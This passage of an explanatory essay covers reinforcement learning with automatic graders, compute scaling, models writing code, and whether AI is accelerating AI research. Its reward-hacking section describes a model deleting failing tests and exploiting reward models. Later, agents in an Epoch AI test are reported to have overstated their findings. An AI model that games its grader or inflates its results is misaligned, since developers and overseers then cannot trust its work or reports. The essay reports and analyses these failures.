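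This partly worked. The last stage of training combined maths, code and other checkable tasks with tasks scored by the reward models. DeepSeek-R1's score on Arena-Hard, a test of answers to open-ended requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Another language model judges that test, so part of the gain may reflect preferences that language models share. But people also liked the answers. On Chatbot Arena, users vote between two anonymous answers, and a week after its release DeepSeek-R1 was tied for first place in the ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

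A weak grader can therefore still improve a model, a possibility that Karpathy's post covers only loosely. But DeepSeek used the reward models in only the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit their flaws when trained on them for longer. For writing, DeepSeek relied mainly on examples that people had checked.

Research judgement is harder to grade automatically. After someone chooses between two projects, the result may take months to arrive and depends partly on luck, and nobody can go back and run the other project under the same conditions. In a conference talk, *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown (2026) discussed partial substitutes for a reliable grader, including model judges, written checklists and code changes made by real programmers. A developer could also have a model predict the results of finished studies and score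 the predictions automatically. That would train one component of research judgement, but it would not teach the model which questions are worth asking.

The range of work a program can check also grows as people build new tools. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because it was hard to tell whether they were correct. If a model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. People first had to build Lean and its library of definitions, and work in other fields may become checkable once someone builds similar tools for them.

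### How far the skills carry over

DeepSeek tested an intermediate version of R1 before and after training on graded maths, programming, science and logic questions. This training used no reward for writing or helpfulness.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| Codeforces, competition programming (rating) | 1,534 | 1,687 |
| MMLU-Pro, academic multiple choice | 74.1 | 83.8 |
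| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 17.8 | 28.2 |
| IFEval, following instructions about format | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| Arena-Hard, open-ended requests | 77.0 | 73.2 |

The gains were large on tests that resemble the training questions, including MMLU-Pro, since 22,000 of the training questions were multiple-choice science. On tests of instruction following and open-ended requests, scores hardly changed, or rose on some tests and fell on others. Factual recall also rose, but the graded training was probably restoring most of what an earlier round of fine-tuning had lost, since R1-Zero had scored 30.3 on the same test.

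Nanochat shows a similar pattern on a small scale, as its 32-layer model did slightly worse on some other tests after practising word problems. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. Labs are instead buying more tasks that resemble paid work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. They would have less reason to do this if practice on mathematics were enough to teach those skills.

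### Reward hacking

A model can sometimes satisfy a grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts to fix a bug. In 15 it tries honestly and fails, and in the other it deletes the failing test, after which the remaining tests pass. The average reward is 1/16, so the cheating attempt has an advantage (its reward minus the average) of 0.94 and each honest one has −0.06. The update uses only the reward, so it makes deleting tests more probable. After enough steps, a rare trick can become the model's usual method.

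Models can also look up a published solution, or read later versions of a code repository that already contain the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to such tricks as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said it takes many rounds of revision. Even when a model doesn't cheat, a grader can reward poor work. The nanochat chapter describes a model that got full marks on a discount problem despite slightly wrong reasoning, because the grader checked only the final number.

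DeepSeek reported an example from training with its helpfulness reward model. As training continued, the reward rose but the model's reasoning got worse, as measured by its performance on Codeforces programming problems. The falling score is not conclusive evidence that the model was exploiting the grader, since practice on ordinary requests could also have weakened its programming. Human ratings of the same answers would have settled the question. Google had seen a milder version in 2016, when extra training raised its translation system's BLEU score but not its human ratings.

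DeepSeek avoided reward models for maths and programming because it had found that they could be exploited in this way. A rule that compares a number with an answer key has fewer weaknesses, but it works only for tasks that have a key. Software tasks are graded with a set of tests that several different programs may pass. One interviewee pointed out that some of those programs are much better designed than others, but they all earn the same reward.

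### From pretraining to post-training

Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new post-training methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The exact saving depends on the test, and the estimate rests on limited data.

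GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was an unusually large pretrained model. An Epoch AI analyst told the news site Transformer that OpenAI thought it was worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 followed in August and was better at many useful tasks, although OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before.

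Epoch AI explains why OpenAI did not simply apply the new methods to GPT-4.5: each attempt costs more on a larger model, OpenAI lacked enough good tasks, and competitors were pressing it to release something soon. OpenAI probably still used more total compute to develop GPT-5, including experiments, than to develop GPT-4.5.

Post-training gains were cheap because spending started from a small base, but this could not last long. By one estimate, post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million in the illustration above would become $20 million after four months, matching the pretraining bill, and $200 million after eight. From then on, each further increase raises the whole training budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, to need more compute than GPT-4.5.

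Other developers also increased their reinforcement learning compute. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for its predecessor o1, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that the labs' main focus was on scaling up reinforcement learning further.

### Returns to more reinforcement learning

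Pretraining loss falls along a power law. Khatri and colleagues found that the success rate in reinforcement learning follows an S-shaped curve that levels off. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters practising maths, and fitted this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^k)

R₀ is the starting success rate, R_max is the ceiling, C is the compute spent, C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and k determines how steep the curve is. If R₀ is 0.20, k is 1 and R_max is 0.61, their estimate for their best method, the success rate is 0.41 at C_mid, 0.51 at three times that compute and 0.57 at nine times.

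The performance ceiling depends on the training method. Storing the numbers in the final layer at 32 bits raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, and the method is sensitive to this mismatch. Some methods that did better on a small budget did worse on a large one. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted its result at 100,000.

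Each curve applies to one model and one set of questions. When a curve levels off, the model has learned about as much as it can from those questions, though a larger model reached a higher ceiling. The formula therefore implies that a developer cannot keep improving a model by adding compute alone, but it does not show that reinforcement learning in general is near a limit.

Shen and colleagues measured how best to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning in their chess models. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. When compute is limited, a poorly pretrained model finds too few right moves to learn from during reinforcement learning. As compute grows, extra pretraining helps less and reinforcement learning becomes more useful.

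Models with a lower pretraining loss also solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more text improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The researchers found the same relationship in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on models the size of GPT-5, so the best way to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning at that scale is unknown outside the companies that train them.

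## AI systems that write code and do AI research

Training on automatically graded programming tasks has made language models good at writing conventional code. Developers once had to choose between writing rules and training a network, but they can now ask a trained network to write the rules. The result is an ordinary program that people can read and test, which Karpathy calls Software 1.0. The same skill lets models work on the code used to train later models.

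### Programs written by models

Suppose a firm wants to extract the total and the due date from 100,000 electronic invoices. It could send each one to a language model, which would take 200 million tokens at 2,000 tokens per invoice, and the model might read two similar invoices differently. Or it could ask the model to write a program that extracts both items, which might take 100,000 tokens, including corrections. The program would then use almost no compute and treat identical invoices identically, and an engineer could trace its errors to specific lines of code.

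A program also avoids some of the mistakes that language models make, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9. If the model writes `max(9.11, 9.9)` and runs it, the answer is 9.9, because the computer does the comparison.

Chollet's objection that every new style of input forces another hand-written rule is weaker now that a model can add the rule in a minute and rerun all the earlier tests. Rules still don't suit every task. For example, nobody can state in code what separates two similar dog breeds, so a program that sorts photographs of them still has to call a trained network.

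The largest examples so far of AI writing code are rewrites of existing software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The old version had about 535,000 lines. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot programming agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, one engineer led most of the work with a team's support. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

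AI models are unusually well suited to rewriting existing software because the old program serves as a specification. Engineers can give both versions the same input and compare the outputs. A new product has no such reference, so someone has to decide what it should do.

Readable code is also less of an advantage in a program this large. At 400 lines an hour, which is fast for careful review, one person would need 2,000 hours, about a working year, to read GitHub's 800,000 lines. Engineers can inspect any part of such a program but not all of it, so they depend on tests, much as they do with a neural network. They can still trace a fault to its cause, which is rarely possible with trained weights.

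Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Besides writing code, developers have to choose what to build, review the code and release it, and AI has probably sped up those tasks less.

### Searching for network designs

In talks in 2017, Jeff Dean of Google described the usual recipe for a machine learning system as "ML expertise + data + computation". He asked whether it could become "data + 100X computation". Experts were scarce and computation was getting cheaper, so it would be worthwhile to let computers try many designs.

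Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, also at Google, had just tried this in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A small network, the controller, generated a description of an image classifier one choice at a time, such as the height, width or number of filters in a layer. The system then built and trained the classifier and measured its accuracy on held-out images. The controller received that accuracy as its reward, so it became more likely to generate designs similar to the successful ones.

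On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the controller tried 12,800 designs using 800 GPUs. The best had an error rate of 3.65%, 0.09 percentage points lower than the best earlier network of a similar kind. The gain was small for a search that trained far more than Dean's 100 networks. Later work reduced the compute needed by searching for one small block of layers and repeating it, and by letting candidate designs share weights so that each did not have to train from scratch.

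The search still depended on human expertise, because people decided which designs the controller could choose from. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking designs at random, combined with weight sharing, did about as well as leading search methods. Evidently, people had already limited the choices to good designs. The Transformer, the biggest design change of those years, came from human researchers and was not among the designs the controller could choose.

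### Proposing, running and scoring code

Language models widened the menu to anything that a person can write as a program. Google DeepMind used this idea in FunSearch (2023) and then in AlphaEvolve (2025). The loop has four steps:

1. Propose. The system shows a language model some earlier programs with their scores and asks for an improved version.
2. Run. A computer executes the new program.
3. Score. An automatic grader measures the result.
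4. Keep. The system stores the good programs and draws on them for the next request.

One example is packing parcels into boxes that hold 10 kilograms. The parcels weigh 6, 7, 3 and 4 kilograms and arrive in that order. One program puts each parcel in the first box with room. It puts the 3 with the 6, then needs a third box for the 4. A revised program puts each parcel in the fullest box with room. It puts the 3 with the 7 and the 4 with the 6, so it needs only two boxes. The system would score both programs on thousands of lists of parcels, since a rule that does better on one list may do worse on another. It would also keep some programs that are not the best, because they sometimes contain an idea that leads to a better program.

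The language model's weights don't have to change during the search. Its knowledge of code makes its proposals far better than random edits, and the grader discards the bad ones.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The plain method takes 64, and the best previous method for this case, from 1969, takes 49. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time.

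Karpathy released a small version of the loop, called *autoresearch*, in March 2026. An agent edits a training script, trains a small model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the loss falls. In about two days and 700 attempts, the agent found about 20 improvements. Together they cut the time *nanochat* needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

### How far agents get on a well-optimised problem

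METR compared how much agents and people improve the NanoGPT speedrun per dollar spent. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that a 1% speed-up takes a person about 16 hours, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then gave agents the March 2026 record, a training run of about 86 seconds, to improve.

Agents typically improve quickly at first and then stop finding gains. Suppose an agent gains 1% for its first $1,000, reaches 1.2% at $3,000, and finds nothing more. A person who gains 1% for every $2,500 would be at only 0.4% after $1,000, but would catch up at $3,000 and reach 4% at $10,000. METR calls the amount at which the person catches up, $3,000 here, the agent's expenditure horizon. Its estimates for the tested agents ranged from $0 to about $3,000, so autonomous work had made little difference to the contest.

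The raw results had looked better because running times vary by chance and the loop keeps the edit with the best time. If timings typically vary by 0.4%, the fastest of 100 useless edits will look about 1% faster than the original. When METR repeated the measurements, the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, though METR judged that the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best agents' changes.

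The low figures do not cover people working with agents, and METR's set-up probably wasted money. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

### Tests of whole research projects

A speedrun has a set goal and a set measure of progress. In ordinary research, someone has to find a promising idea, design a fair test for it and interpret the result.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. In the paper's method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents also overstated their findings in their write-ups, which a research manager with many agents would have to rely on.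 The test used only one human method, and another might have been easier or harder to match.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents two research questions that people had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are a small sample, and researchers may favour their own approach to a question. Even so, the finding that agents were competent at engineering but weak at research agrees with Epoch AI's result. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic similarly reports from its staff's experience that Claude matches skilled people at running experiments that someone has specified but lags behind them in choosing goals.

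Shorter pieces of research work show faster improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents complete internal research tasks on their own:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

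People mostly use agents as assistants. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, tested how much a better assistant helps by randomly assigning participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which means they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a survey, but the experiment covers only one task, and it has a clear score, the kind of task agents do best.

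### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Amounts of code are a poor guide to how much all this speeds up a company's research. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that standard economic models then imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. A simple model of this kind is

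research = code^s × (other work)^(1−s)

where s is the importance of code. If s is one-third and other work stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or 2 times, the research.

Kwa assumed that each line of code is as useful as before, and he notes that some of his METR colleagues disagree. The software releases that Demirer and colleagues counted suggest a lower figure. A 180% rise in code with a 30% rise in releases implies an s of about 0.25, so eight times the code would yield about 1.7 times the research.

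METR could examine the question more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic gave it access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the assessment, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

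METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

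METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace went from 1 to 2, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, staff put little effort into their answers, and one person's speed-up does not carry over to a whole company.

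Another possible cause is a change in training methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up in three of four measures that start in 2023. The best fit was two separate straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, whose scores rose two to three times as fast. But Anthropic had released its first reasoning model by February 2025, so the switch to reasoning models alone does not easily explain a faster pace from October.

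Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR said the company had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and other work.

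Outsiders can check the benchmark trend, which is compatible with a modest acceleration, but not the material that persuaded METR of a larger one. METR did disclose which kinds of evidence were missing, and it publicly criticised Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The twofold estimate seems best treated as the informed judgement of a group with unusual access.

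### Whether faster research feeds on itself

If better models speed up the research that produces better models, progress could keep accelerating. It could also slow down, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. Researchers summarise this balance with a number r, the returns to research effort, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

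Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research per month. With r = 0.5, the next doubling of efficiency needs four times the total effort, while the pace of research has only doubled, so it takes twice as long. With r = 2, it needs only 1.4 times the total effort, so it takes 0.7 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones take:

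| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3.0 months | 2.1 months |

In the last row, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 20 months, which no real process can achieve. Genewein and colleagues expect limits to bend such a curve into an S shape, but they say nobody knows when.

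Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. They cite evidence that staff at leading labs grew two- to threefold a year, that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, and that the stock of chips grew 3.3-fold. If staff grew 2.5-fold and chips made up the other two-thirds of the cost, research effort grew by 2.5^(1/3) × 3.3^(2/3), or about threefold a year. The value of r then depends on which estimate of software progress is right:

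| Estimate of software progress | Gain per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest runs | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), pretraining | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Ho (2026), including post-training | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The dispute over how fast software improves is therefore also about whether the feedback can sustain itself. The lower figures may be the better guide for a lab with a fixed set of chips, because such a lab would miss the extra gains that come with larger runs.

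AI does not yet do all the research, so self-sustaining acceleration also requires each gain in ability to raise research productivity enough. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that one more point on Epoch AI's index would have to raise productivity by 15%. They estimate that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and that it has been rising. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold rise in productivity and 15% to a fourfold rise. METR's result does not settle whether Anthropic's acceleration is self-sustaining, because a company can speed up while its staff and chips are growing. Self-sustaining acceleration would continue without that growth.

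### Experiments, data and dividing the work

Even with high returns to research, a shortage of one input could limit progress. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If research effort equals labour^(1/3) × experiments^(2/3), a hundred times as much AI labour on the same chips would give only 100^(1/3), or about 4.6, times the effort. If labour could not replace experiments at all, the extra labour would add nothing. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how well labour replaces experiments, and it was inconclusive.

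Better researchers may need fewer or smaller experiments. Runs in the NanoGPT contest take under two minutes, and other developers have widely adopted Muon, an optimiser invented for it. But finding another design like the Transformer, whose advantage grew with scale, may still require large runs.

Data limits which abilities can accelerate, because a better training algorithm doesn't supply facts or expert judgements missing from the training data. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones, since their results are often easy to check automatically. METR's estimate, which covers well-specified tasks, fits that pattern.

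Work is also hard to divide among many agents. If an agent finds $3,000 worth of improvements, running it twice finds less than $6,000 worth, because both runs tend to find the same ones. Agents may also be unable to improve some parts of the work. Suppose training has two stages that cost $50 each, and agents can improve only one. Making that stage ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 to $55, and making it a hundred times cheaper cuts it to $50.50. Progress would be fast at first and then stall until agents learned to improve the other stage.

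METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress at Anthropic within 12 months. It was not confident of this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

### What each side expects

The case for rapid feedback relies on the recent trend. Agents' success rate on two- to four-hour tasks at OpenAI doubled in seven months, and METR found an acceleration that many forecasters had not expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, less than a year away. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, also records the opposite view from a July 2025 workshop, that AI in research is a mundane extension of existing software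 tools. That view is harder to hold after METR's findings. A milder version, that agents speed up parts of the work but people and chips limit overall progress, still fits the failures on complete research projects, the short expenditure horizons and the 9% estimate.

If AI systems greatly speed up the development of better AI systems, the most valuable input will be compute for running them as researchers, and the company with the best unreleased model will gain an advantage over its rivals even without more chips. Human staff numbers and the size of each training run will matter less than they have. There are early signs of this shift in spending. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, or about $600,000 over a working year, though running the models costs OpenAI less than it charges customers.

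If bottlenecks limit how much AI labour can speed up research, progress will continue to follow the growth in chips for experiments and the supply of new data and good graders. AI would then greatly speed up work that is easy to check, while people would still choose the problems. OpenAI's researchers already seem to value coding agents about as highly as other major inputs. When asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, their median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

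A slowdown in the supply of chips would test the two views better than any benchmark. If feedback is strong, software would keep improving at an increasing rate, whereas under the bottleneck view its progress would slow too. Until then, the most useful evidence would be the labs' own records of how much they spend on staff, experiments and AI systems that do research, and how much each contributes. Cunningham and colleagues asked for these figures in September 2026, when they could find no public data on how much compute labs use to run AI for research.
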